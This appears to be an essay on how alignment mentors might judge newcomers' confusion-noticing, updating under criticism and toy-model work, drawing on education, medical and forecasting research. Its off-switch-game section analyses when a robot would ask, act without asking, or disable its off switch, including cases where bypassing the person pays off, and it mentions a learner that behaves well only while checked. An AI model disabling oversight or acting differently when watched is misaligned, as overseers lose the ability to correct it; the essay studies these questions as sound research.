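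Suppose a fellow makes up an example while reading an abstract. The first sentence is about learners whose predictions eventually agree, so the fellow imagines two weather forecasters who differ in January and agree by June. According to the next sentence, the learners never see the same data. An alert fellow notices that the example no longer fits, because both forecasters saw the same weather. Another fellow reads on without noticing. A mentor could see this difference within an hour. But Wentworth didn't know whether the exercise had a lasting effect on the skill, let alone whether people who were good at it became good theorists.

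When Karnofsky encouraged people to enter the ELK contest, he thought that much of what a good hire at ARC needed, though not all of it, was the ability to ask naive questions relentlessly until satisfied with their own understanding. Reading a draft of the ELK report, he had asked why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. The writers had assumed that readers would see what was wrong with those steps, and they changed the report to explain it. He also found it easier to ask good naive questions when trying to solve a problem than when only trying to understand it. That suggests giving newcomers a problem to solve before judging their questions.

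The important part of Karnofsky's criterion is "until satisfied". Someone who is easily satisfied will stop after one question, while someone who never checks their understanding may ask twenty without understanding any better.

### A nod and a "therefore"

A mentor might explain to two fellows why trust should pass along a chain. In this version of the project, one learner trusts another about a question if it would adopt the other's estimate on hearing it. The mentor says, "Ada's learner trusts Ben's, and Ben's trusts Carla's, so Ada's should trust Carla's. Does that make sense?"

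The first fellow nods and says that trust works like "taller than". The second asks to go back to the word "therefore" and says, "I tried it with rain. My neighbour forecasts well by watching the clouds, so I'd take their word for it. They would take a phone app's word. I don't feel I should believe the app, but I can't say which step is wrong." The mentor asks what the fellow would need to know before believing the app. "I'd need to know whether my neighbour is good at choosing apps. I've only seen that they're good at reading clouds."

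The second fellow has found the gap. Ada's learner has grounds to trust Ben's learner about rain, but the argument also needs Ben's learner to be a good judge of other learners. At first, the second fellow knew only that this step felt confusing. The first fellow saw no reason to examine it because a comparison had made the conclusion seem natural, much as memories of calm doctors did for Yudkowsky.

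The mentor would have learned almost nothing if the first fellow had only nodded. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on difficult topics in research methods. About a third of the tutors' questions were of the "Do you understand?" kind. Students said "yes" 57% of the time and "no" 7% of the time, and otherwise didn't answer. How often students said "yes" had almost no linear relation to how well they did in the course, but students who more often said "no" tended to get higher exam scores (a correlation of 0.42).

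Person and colleagues took this as a sign that good students are more aware of what they don't understand. But students who asked more questions did no better, and if anything slightly worse. About a third of students' questions came from a gap or conflict they had noticed, as when one student looked at a graph and said, "But I thought the lines had to intersect for the interaction to be significant?" Asking such a question is very close to noticing confusion. Yet the share of these questions was not reliably related to exam scores or grades (correlations of 0.15 and 0.32), though 27 students were too few to distinguish a modest relation from none.

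| What the tutor could observe | Correlation with exam score |
|---|---|
| Total number of questions | −0.22 |
| Share of questions prompted by a gap or conflict | 0.15 |
| Share of questions about why, how or what if | 0.44 |
| Share of "no" answers to "Do you understand?" | 0.42 |
| Share of answers that were wrong, vague or missing | −0.52 |

The students' answers to the tutors' questions best predicted their exam scores. A mentor would therefore learn more by asking the first fellow why Ada's learner should believe Carla's than by counting either fellow's questions. But the exams tested settled material from the same course, and nobody has followed theory fellows to see whether those who locate gaps go on to do better research.

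### How people misjudge their own understanding

The first fellow might sincerely believe that they understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which Rozenblit and Keil showed how easily people overestimate their understanding. After learning a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, people rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

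In experiments, people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Arguments about AI alignment are mostly about mechanisms, such as how a kind of training might produce a model that tells people what they expect to hear. Newcomers therefore probably overestimate how well they understand these arguments, although nobody seems to have tested this. Other researchers have found the same overconfidence in experts as well as novices, so mentors should expect to have it too.

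A later experiment linked the drop in ratings to producing an explanation, not just to thinking about the subject for longer. Asking a fellow to explain an argument on the spot may therefore reveal gaps in their understanding better than telling them to go away and reflect on it. New alignment researchers are often advised to use explanations to test claims too. When something makes no sense, they should ask people they respect to explain it, including any jargon, as if to an intelligent high-school student. If these explanations keep failing, perhaps nobody has understood the idea properly yet.

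*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that this illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get. A fellow who has read a fluent AI summary of a proof could be quite sure they follow it when they don't. A mentor can check by asking them to reconstruct one step on a whiteboard, without a screen.

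### Whether observers can tell

Confusion typically shows on the face as a lowered brow and tightened eyelids. D'Mello and Graesser trace the observation about frowning to Darwin and write that observers can detect confusion from the face. But studies in which observers label learners' states from moment to moment show that this ability is limited.

McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues (2007), in *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments*, filmed 28 students as they worked with a computer tutor for 32 minutes. Each student then watched their own video and labelled their state every 20 seconds as confusion, boredom, frustration or one of several others. Another student and two trained judges labelled the same video. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.06 between the learner and the other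 student, 0.11 and 0.13 between the learner and each of the two judges, and 0.31 between the two judges.

Agreement was much better at moments that observers had picked out themselves, reaching 0.71 between the trained judges, but it was still only 0.31 and 0.24 between the judges and the learner. These figures combine all the states, and confusion was easier to recognise from facial movements than boredom, which looked like a blank face. A mentor who sees a fellow frown at a line of a proof is probably right to ask about it, but the absence of a frown is poor evidence that the fellow is following.

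Training and extra information don't seem to solve the problem. D'Mello, Dowell and Graesser (2013), in *Unimodal and Multimodal Human Perception of Naturalistic Non-Basic Affective States*, gave untrained observers different combinations of learners' faces, speech and the context of the lesson, and kappa never rose above 0.183. In another study with the same kind of tutor, two accomplished teachers labelled learners' states but did not agree reliably with each other or with the learners. Watching a learner for longer may help. Hoque, Kaliouby and Picard (2009) found high agreement among people who watched a learner's whole 30-minute session, but agreement fell below chance when coders saw only eight-second clips. Mentors, who spend an hour at a time with a fellow, are in a better position than the coders who saw short clips.

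Looking confused is an imperfect sign of noticing one's own confusion. In one widely used classroom method, according to *The Confrustion Constellation*, observers count a learner as confused if they appear to be "having difficulty understanding". A fellow can look lost without knowing which sentence lost them, and another can calmly write down the exact line that doesn't follow.

What students say is easier to judge than their facial expressions. In Person and colleagues' study, judges working from transcripts chose the same category for 81% of a sample of students' questions and agreed on 89% of their ratings of answers. These are raw percentages, which run higher than kappas, so the comparison with the video studies is rough. Still, the results suggest that two mentors reading the same notes could agree on whether a fellow had located a gap, though agreeing on whether the gap mattered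 would be harder.

### Nerves and status

Person and colleagues list several costs of asking a question in class that may also apply in one-to-one tutoring. Students may reveal their ignorance and lose status, or seem unable to solve problems independently. Saying "no, I don't understand" can sound like a complaint about the tutor's explanation. A fellow has further reasons to hide confusion, since the mentor who hears about it may also write their reference and help decide whether to extend their fellowship. Some fellows will be reluctant to question a senior researcher.

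Newcomers may hide confusion from themselves too. They often assume that not understanding something means they are stupid, when the writer may have explained it badly or the claim may be wrong. A fellow who thinks this will take their confusion as a sign of low ability and study harder. Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues point out in *Says Who?* that learners who don't expect to overcome an obstacle may go from concentration to frustration without passing through confusion. Learners also filter what they show, and sometimes can't name their own state. So a mentor might see that a fellow is irritable or withdrawn and never learn that the mood began with a sensible doubt about one line of the text.

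Status can also encourage people to announce their confusion, because doing so is an easy way to seem thoughtful where people admire those who notice it. A confident newcomer who knows the local phrases will then look better than a nervous one who has found a real gap.

Mentors can make it easier to admit confusion by replacing "Does that make sense?" with a question that assumes there is a weak point, such as "Which step are you least sure of?" They can ask for the answer in writing after the meeting, which helps people who think slowly or dislike interrupting. Mentors could also create confusion on purpose. D'Mello and Graesser made learners more confused by having two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, disagree about the merits of a research study. A mentor could similarly give a group of fellows a proof with one step missing, tell them that it may contain a flaw, and compare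 what they find. The warning would make the exercise fairer to nervous fellows by giving everyone permission to object, but it would also make the task easier than research, where nothing warns them that a step is missing.

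## Changing one's mind under criticism

When someone finds that a proof is missing a step, its author has to decide how much of the proof to give up. A fellow who updates well changes their mind as much as the argument warrants and keeps whatever survives the criticism. A strong argument from another newcomer should persuade them more than a weak one from the mentor.

Suppose a fellow on the trust project proposes that one learner may trust another that has a good track record and warns people when it is unsure. The mentor points out that the second learner could satisfy the condition about warnings by attaching one to every answer, which would make the warnings worthless. The objection applies only to that condition, not to the one about track record. A fellow who updates well might keep the track record condition and add that the second learner must give some answers without a warning,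 and be right more often on those than on the answers with warnings.

Other fellows might respond in ways that look similar during the meeting. A deferential fellow removes the condition because the mentor disliked it, and would have done so just as quickly if the mentor had given no reason. An agreeable fellow thanks the mentor for a great point and brings back the same definition a week later. A discouraged fellow throws out the whole definition, including the track record, and asks for a new project. Wentworth thought that people find it easier to look for problems in a plan if they aren't too attached to it and have a second or third approach to try. The discouraged fellow may not have another approach.

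A change in confidence should match the force of the argument that prompted it. Suppose a fellow is 60% confident in a definition, which is odds of 3 to 2, and thinks that an objection this serious is half as likely to turn up against a sound definition as against an unsound one. Halving the odds gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. Dropping to 5% would be an overreaction, and staying at 60% would ignore the objection. The "half as likely" is a judgment, so two sensible people might disagree about how far to move. A sound definition has no valid counterexamples, so if one is found, confidence in that exact wording should fall to zero at once.

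### The critic is also the judge

Adam Shimi counted being able to make mistakes and update among the traits that Refine should have selected for more strictly. To select for it, a mentor has to know which changes of mind were good ones, and several things make that difficult:

1. The mentor supplies most of the criticism that a fellow receives.
2. Mentors usually raise objections that they believe are right.
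3. The same mentor decides whether the fellow responded well.
4. To someone who believes an objection, accepting it looks like good judgment and rejecting it looks like a mistake.
5. No experiment will show during the programme whether the objection was right.

A fellow who accepts every objection can look like one with excellent judgment. This concern applies most when a mentor says that a definition of trust misses what people mean by the word, and least when the criticism is mathematical, since anyone can check whether a counterexample satisfies a definition.

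Suppose a mentor raises 100 objections over several years, of which 80 are right. One fellow accepts them all. Two others judge each objection for themselves. One of these two judges correctly 90% of the time and the other 70%, and each is equally accurate on the mentor's right and wrong objections.

| Fellow | Objections accepted | Correct responses | Mentor's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
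| Accepts everything | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Judges correctly 90% of the time | 74 | 90 | 18 |
| Judges correctly 70% of the time | 62 | 70 | 14 |

For example, a mentor might be comparing three fellows, one who defers to critics and two who think for themselves, knowing only how many objections each accepted. The deferential fellow accepted the most. The count is a fair guide to which of the other two has better judgment, because the better judge also accepts more objections.

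Deferring to the mentor can also be sensible, since a deferential fellow responds correctly more often than the weaker independent judge, and a newcomer in the second week may well be the weaker judge. But a fellow who always defers catches none of the mentor's mistakes. In a field that corrects itself slowly, catching them may be worth more than the extra correct answers.

### Yielding to a wrong objection

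Suppose a mentor objects that a learner's track record is worthless because the learner may change after people have checked it. The definition in the fellow's notes already avoids this problem because it covers only learners that have stopped changing. The fellow deletes that condition anyway, and the mentor sees a quick and graceful concession. Some of the newcomers who dropped the idea of using AI to help align AI after experienced researchers called it bad may have conceded too much in the same way.

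Medical trainees go along with other people's errors even when they could check the answer. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes an experiment in which medical students working in hospitals practised putting a needle into a model knee. The model already had needle holes in the wrong place, and most of the students put the needle there too. In another experiment, most medical and nursing students reported false vital signs after hearing people secretly working with the researchers report the same values. A theory fellow can't check what a mentor says against anything as definite as a pulse.

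In a simulation at two Canadian technical colleges, 37 of 50 students successfully challenged an anaesthetist. Students from one college spoke up significantly more often than those from the other, so a fellow's readiness to argue with a mentor may partly reflect where they trained.

### Resisting a right one

Suppose the mentor describes a learner that answers carefully only while people are checking, and the fellow replies that such a learner doesn't seem very likely. In a LessWrong discussion, a commenter who was apparently Wentworth called this a common mistake among newcomers, who argue about the probability of the particular failure and don't ask how many other failures resemble it. The mentor's learner represents the large class of learners whose checked answers are better than their unchecked ones, whether by design or by accident.

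But the fellow may have heard a poor version of a good objection. If the mentor said only "that won't work", it was reasonable for the fellow to keep the definition, even though the mentor was right. Before deciding that a fellow is stubborn, a mentor should ask them to restate the objection. If they can't, that is better evidence that the mentor explained it poorly than that the fellow is stubborn.

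### Resisting a wrong one

The fellow who is right to resist an objection is the hardest to recognise, because the mentor believes the objection and thinks the fellow is just refusing to accept it. In the same discussion, another researcher complained that the alignment community dismisses ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons. This researcher thought that rewarding an AI for making people smile was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but wrote that nobody had given a clear mechanism by which it must fail.

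Someone who appears to be Wentworth replied that in such a young field nobody will prove that an idea works or fails. The reply's advice was that most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to succeed, and perhaps one or two should keep working on them so that not everyone makes the same bet. This seems sensible for a whole field, but to a mentor, those one or two people will look like fellows who won't take good advice.

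Resistance can also be so polite that a mentor misses it. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight senior obstetrics trainees faced a simulated case in which their supervisor made a decision that endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported clinical information that the supervisor already had, and others arranged the facts to try to change the supervisor's mind. A theory fellow might similarly say, "The learners in my definition have stopped changing," and leave the mentor to notice that the objection no longer applies.

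When a fellow resists criticism, their later responses can help a mentor tell good reasons from stubbornness. A fellow with a good reason can usually say what would change their mind, and may return with an argument the mentor hasn't heard, while a stubborn one tends to repeat their first reply. This test isn't reliable, since a clever fellow can spend months inventing new arguments for a bad definition.

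### Training a "shoulder John"

In summer 2022, Wentworth tried to separate understanding a mentor's criticism from accepting it. His MATS participants spent two days practising predicting how he would respond to ideas, and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. He called the exercise "train a shoulder John". According to *Shoulder Advisors 101*, the term "shoulder advisor" comes from cartoons in which a tiny figure advises a character making a decision.

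Participants who can predict the standard objections don't need a mentor present to find them. But Wentworth found the exercise relatively costly and didn't think most groups should copy it.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought the most important part might be keeping the imagined adviser at a distance from one's own thinking. Kulveit had the impression that too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer", which pushed them to think in a crude version of the basic concepts Yudkowsky uses to divide up the problem. Kulveit thought this had probably harmed alignment research on average.

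Wentworth replied that he had chosen the shoulder adviser idea to keep his model and Yudkowsky's separate from the participants' own. He thought this had worked pretty well, because the participants who told him they had predicted his objection made their claim anyway. He granted that this wasn't quite direct evidence that they kept a separate ontology.

The concession matters because Kulveit was worried about concepts more than conclusions. A participant could reject Wentworth's view on every question and still ask only the questions that make sense in his terms. Testing for this would require comparing how participants described the alignment problem before and after the exercise, preferably with a control group. Neither Wentworth nor Kulveit reported such a comparison.

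The reader who learned at a conference that their research ideas were really topics credited a version of this exercise and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky. That may have been good updating, but the same thing would happen if a newcomer gave up an idea because two well-known people disliked it.

The exercise suggests a test mentors could use. A fellow writes down the objection they expect from their mentor and, separately, whether they would accept it. The mentor can then check the prediction against the actual objection. A fellow who predicts it correctly and explains why they disagree understands the mentor's view without having adopted it. But a good score would show only that the fellow knows one mentor's views, and they might get it just by reading everything that mentor wrote.

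### Forecasters who move in small steps

The best large body of evidence on belief revision comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of world events and could revise their estimates until each question closed. For example, a volunteer who raised their estimate of the chance that a president would leave office from 25% to 45%, then cut it to 9%, made two updates, of 20 and 36 percentage points.

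Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters and 481 questions in *Small steps to accuracy*. They assessed each person's updating habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so the same lucky guess couldn't affect both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and answering 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

The average update was 20 points. With other habits held equal, a forecaster whose updates averaged 10 points had a better predicted score (0.33) than one whose updates averaged 31 (0.39). Forecasters who revised often also did better, but people who re-entered the same estimate did slightly worse.

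These habits were very stable. The correlation between the two halves was 0.79 for the size of updates and 0.98 for their frequency, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations could use updating patterns to identify skilled people before they have a track record. Alignment mentors also have to judge people who lack a track record.

Advising people to make smaller updates would be a mistake, though. When the team recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, accuracy worsened by up to 4%, and 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates. People who moved in small steps did well mainly because their first estimates were good and needed little correction. Frequent updaters started no better than others but improved over time.

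Much of this doesn't apply to theory. The average forecaster attempted 113 questions and updated on 43 of them, while a theory fellow may face only a few serious objections in ten weeks. The forecasters also worked alone without seeing anyone else's estimates, so the study doesn't show how to tell updating from deference. Most importantly, their forecasts could eventually be scored against what happened. Without such scores, a mentor who sees a fellow make only small changes can't tell whether the fellow's first idea was good or the fellow is stubborn.

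Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are much more common, as in drug trials, whose data come in a few highly informative steps. Evidence in theoretical work can arrive the same way. A fellow who abandons a definition overnight because of one valid counterexample has updated correctly, but a mentor looking for small steps would mark them down.

A fellow can also drift steadily towards the mentor's view without deferring. Someone who starts out 40% confident of proving a theorem by the symposium should become a little less confident each week that no proof arrives. If the mentor doubted from the beginning that the proof would come in time, the two will slowly come to agree.

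### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for a number, show them an adviser's number and let them revise. They then calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that two cities are 200 kilometres apart, hears 300 from an adviser and settles on 240, the weight given to the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. When two independent guesses are equally good, averaging them is sensible and gives a weight of 0.5.

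Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's, so they generally rely too much on their own opinion. Many people don't compromise at all, and either keep their first answer or take the adviser's. Participants moved 48% of the way when they had reason to expect good advice, for example because the adviser was an expert. When they knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones.

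People tend to give advice more weight when it comes from an expert and when the question is uncertain. Both conditions apply to a fellow, who may also need the adviser to write a reference. Theory fellows are therefore probably more deferential than the average participant, though nobody appears to have measured this.

People weigh advice badly even when they have the information to do better. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a field of dots was moving. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. Each had seven advisers, including one more accurate than they were, one less accurate, and one that behaved exactly like them. In one of the two experiments, participants also read a description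 of how well they and the adviser had performed.

The researchers used Bayesian methods to calculate the best possible final answer in each trial. Participants relied more on better advisers, which generally improved their answers. But they still gave their own judgment too much weight, even when they knew how good the adviser was. They missed the most potential improvement when the adviser was very good.

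*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends the habit of discounting advice. People would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but they bring in caution from outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can do great harm. The defence applies fairly well to theory, where a fellow who adopts a mentor's mistaken framework may not discover the mistake for years. It applies less well to a single objection, because a fellow loses little by taking one seriously for an afternoon.

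The weight of advice has a serious limitation for mentors. Two people who move from 200 to 240 after the same advice get the same score, even if one found the adviser convincing and the other just wanted to be polite. Advisers in these studies also usually give a number without an argument, and in 111 of the 129 samples participants dealt with them through a computer. An adviser discussing a definition, by contrast, mostly gives reasons.

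Evidence on scientists is a little more relevant. Psychologists who learned the results of replications, in which other researchers repeat an earlier study, changed their beliefs as much as they had predicted, but less than a Bayesian model indicated they should have if they trusted the results. They showed no sign of becoming more critical of replications that threatened their existing beliefs, and the more intellectually humble among them changed their beliefs slightly more. This is fairly encouraging about researchers who have data, but theorists who argue about what trust means have no replications to look at.

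### What a mentor could observe instead

When a fellow changes their mind after criticism, a mentor can ask which part of the objection persuaded them and what they kept of their original view. A fellow who has thought about the objection can answer easily, while one who merely deferred can only point to the mentor's opinion. The question works better a few days later, when the fellow can no longer repeat the mentor's sentences from memory.

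It also helps to see whether a change lasts when the mentor is absent. In *Perceptions of supervision and feedback in PaedCompenda*, a study of doctors training in paediatric practices, supervisors sometimes gave trainees corrections that departed from the guidelines without explaining why. One trainee described leaning towards the preferences of whichever of two supervisors was present, and working somewhere in between when alone. At MATS, a research manager could ask a fellow to explain the current definition in a meeting without the mentor. If the fellow has gone back to the condition they had dropped, they never accepted the objection, though they may have been right not to.

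A stronger check is to raise a deliberately weak objection. PSNet's *Power and conflict* (2015) describes a similar hospital study, in which trainees handled a simulated emergency under a senior anaesthetist who followed a script and made incorrect decisions. The anaesthetist acted either hierarchically or more inclusively, to examine how a superior's behaviour affects trainees' ability to challenge authority.

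A theory mentor could write down several objections before a meeting, rate how strong each one is, and ask a colleague to confirm that one of them is weak, since the mentor may have misjudged it. The mentor then raises them all in the same tone. A fellow who updates well will revise their position in response to the strong objections and explain what is wrong with the weak one. It is worrying if a fellow concedes every point equally or concedes nothing.

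Observers could probably agree on the result. In 30 of 34 cases in the Canadian simulation, three coders agreed on whether the student had successfully challenged the anaesthetist (kappa = 0.75). Agreement would be lower in theoretical work, where the fellow's reply may be subtle and there is no protocol to compare it with.

A fellow who discovers that a mentor's criticism was deliberately weak may stop trusting the mentor's real objections, so mentors should announce at the start of the programme that some of their criticisms will be weak. The announcement makes it easier to object and makes the test less like ordinary research. One concession proves little, since the fellow may be tired or polite, so a mentor would need to repeat the exercise several times. A gentler version is to hand out anonymous written criticisms, some by the mentor and some by other fellows, so that nobody can defer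 to whoever wrote them.

Mentors could also use a task whose answers can be checked. *MATS Models* includes an exercise in which pairs of people estimate how long a computer program will take to run and then run it. If the partners wrote down separate estimates, explained them to each other and revised them before running the program, the mentor could see after twenty programs who moved when the partner was closer to the truth and who held firm when the partner was further away. That would distinguish good updating from deference within an afternoon or two. But the exercise only covers estimates about computer programs, and a fellow who does well at it might still give up a sound definition of trust as soon as a senior researcher disapproved of it.

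## Making progress on a toy case

A toy case is a small version of a problem with every option, probability and payoff written down, so that somebody can work through it completely. Anyone can check the answer, and toy cases have more to do with alignment than other easily checked results, such as a program's running time. On the trust project, a fellow might begin with two learners and a single yes-or-no question, and leave other kinds of reasoner for later.

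A newcomer makes progress on a toy case by stating it exactly, solving it, varying one assumption to see how the answer changes, and saying what the result doesn't cover. A textbook exercise takes similar algebra, but it doesn't stand for a larger problem, so nobody has to ask how the two differ. An analogy does stand for a larger problem, but it isn't exact enough to solve. Somebody who compares trusting an AI to lending money to a friend may have a good point, but they have nothing to solve until they write down the size of the loan and the chance of repayment.

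### A robot and a box of papers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Disabling the off switch counts as acting without asking.

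Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. This is worth +10 to the owner if the papers are rubbish and −10 if they are family letters. The robot puts the chance of rubbish at 0.6. If the owner never errs, the options compare as follows:

- Throwing the box out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the robot if the papers are letters.

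Asking is worth 4 more than acting because the owner prevents an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by asking a person who never errs, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is in the box. The robot gets the +10 only if the papers are rubbish and the owner correctly says yes, and the −10 only if they are letters and the owner wrongly says yes. Asking is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so asking is best only while e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

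*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula for a human who errs with some probability. Its proof leads to 6 − 10e in this case, but where a harmful action goes ahead, the printed theorem mistakenly uses the probability that the human is right instead of the probability that they are wrong. With the box's numbers and a perfect owner, the printed version makes asking worth 2, no better than acting. A newcomer who tried the numbers would know within minutes that something was wrong.

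### Three newcomers, one week

Suppose a mentor gives three fellows this calculation on Monday and asks them to take it further by Friday.

A weak fellow doubles the payoffs to 20, finds that asking is worth 12 − 20e, and reports that the robot should ask when the owner is reliable. This is correct, but the fellow doesn't notice that the cut-off is still 0.4 or wonder why. In another weak response, the fellow adds a second owner, a penalty for interrupting and a robot that learns over time, and by Friday has a more realistic model that they can't solve.

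A fair fellow separates the owner's two possible mistakes, blocking a good action with probability b and allowing a bad one with probability c. Asking is then worth 6 − 6b − 4c. Raising b lowers this value more than raising c by the same amount, because the papers are more likely to be rubbish. The fellow also checks that asking is worth 0 if the owner always says no, the same as switching off, and 2 if the owner always says yes, the same as acting.

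A strong fellow wants to know where 0.4 comes from. They replace 0.6 with p, the robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish, and find that acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − e). So if p is above one half, the robot should ask whenever e is less than 1 − p, which means the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The fellow then realises that p is only the robot's estimate, and works out what happens as the robot grows more confident.

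| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of asking an owner who errs 10% of the time | Owner's error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

If a robot is 95% confident when it should be 60%, it throws the box out. The owner then gets 2 on average but could have had 5. People most need an off switch when a robot is wrong about what they want, and a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

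The strong fellow might end the week by asking how the robot could know e, which can't be answered within the game. When the owner says no, either the owner or the robot has made a mistake. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), inferring both what a person wants and how rational they are from their behaviour requires further assumptions.

Mentors would agree on the arithmetic, and most would probably rank the three fellows the same way. They might disagree about how impressive the point about confidence is, especially if some have known it for years.

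### Changing one assumption

Researchers have extended the off-switch game in the same way, usually by changing one assumption and solving it again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this themselves, using a model of human error in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the owner errs about 27% of the time when the stakes are 10 and 47.5% of the time when they are 1. For the box, where the stakes are 10, asking is worth 3.3 and acting is worth 2, so the robot should ask. For an action with stakes of 1, asking is worth 0.125 and acting is worth 0.2, so the robot should act without asking.

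They also admitted that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide. The household robot, for instance, could lock the door and read the papers.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an AI choose between acting and asking over many steps, with the off-switch game as the special case of a single decision. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person signals their preferences and the robot estimates them from the signal. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

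*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The person knows only the version, and the AI knows only the type of code. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, while running modern code is worth −5 on 1.0 and 5 on 2.0.

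If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person never reasons badly.

Garber and colleagues found a case where the AI should ask a person less often when that person is better informed, which is the opposite of the natural guess. The case has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the person can see only the first digit, the AI should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. A mentor could describe this example to newcomers and ask them to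 predict the answer before calculating it.

Linus Luu, one of Garber's co-authors, was a MATS fellow, so this is a real example of a newcomer making progress on a toy case. But Luu was one of three people who contributed equally, and the senior co-authors included Stuart Russell, who had helped design the original game. A mentor judging Luu would most like to know who thought of hiding information from the person, but a reader can't tell from the paper. The team also left open whether cases like theirs are common in the real world.

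### From a party to a formula

Researchers can vary a toy case like the off-switch game only after someone has invented it. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth gives loose steps for turning an intuition into a formal claim. They are meant for two people, one who has the idea and one who helps express it. His example is the party for ten guests.

1. **Tell a concrete story.** A host is planning the party.
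2. **Make a concrete claim.** The ten invitations have to match.
3. **State a general version.** A system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
4. **Make it formal.** Wentworth's attempt starts with a probability distribution over the states in which the party succeeds. Many of the host's actions must then lead to outcomes that score near the top, on average, for the logarithm of their probability under that distribution.
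5. **Wiggle it.** The pair imagine changing whatever the formula allows to change, as a geometry student might picture a diagram moving, and check that the story allows the same changes.

If anything is still vague at the fourth step, they start again with a story about the vague part.

During the first two steps, the helper keeps asking for physical examples. At the third, they ask the other person to repeat the claim slowly, name each important thing in it, and say what kind of thing it is. Later, they ask whether the story and the formula can vary in the same ways.

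The last check can expose a serious mistake. Suppose the party could be on Friday or Saturday. A formula that scored each invitation separately would give Friday and Saturday invitations the same score, but sending five of each would ruin the party. The formula therefore has to score the invitations together. The same check works on the box of papers. A real robot could put the box in the garage until the owner had time to look, but the game doesn't include that option.

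Wentworth attributes to Nate Soares the claim that going from an intuition to a formal argument involves at most two people, with the second only helping. He says the description is his own and that he hasn't asked Soares whether he endorses it. He gives no evidence for the limit, but a paper with six authors wouldn't refute it, since two of them could have taken that step before the others joined.

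If the claim is right, a mentor will see little of this ability in a group meeting. To see it, the mentor would have to be the second person, and would then struggle to tell how much of the progress came from their own questions. A helper who asks what kind of thing a "direction" is may have done half the work of defining it. Another fellow could help instead while the mentor listens, and the two fellows could swap roles the following week.

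### What Ngo's fellows have worked on

On one of his MATS pages, Richard Ngo lists three recent projects by people he mentored:

- understanding how a person's past, present and future selves relate, by treating them as players in a game whose interests partly conflict;
- describing neural circuits with models of evolution in which selection acts at several levels, such as individuals and groups;
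- extending results on Löbian cooperation, in which programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will, to cases that involve probabilities.

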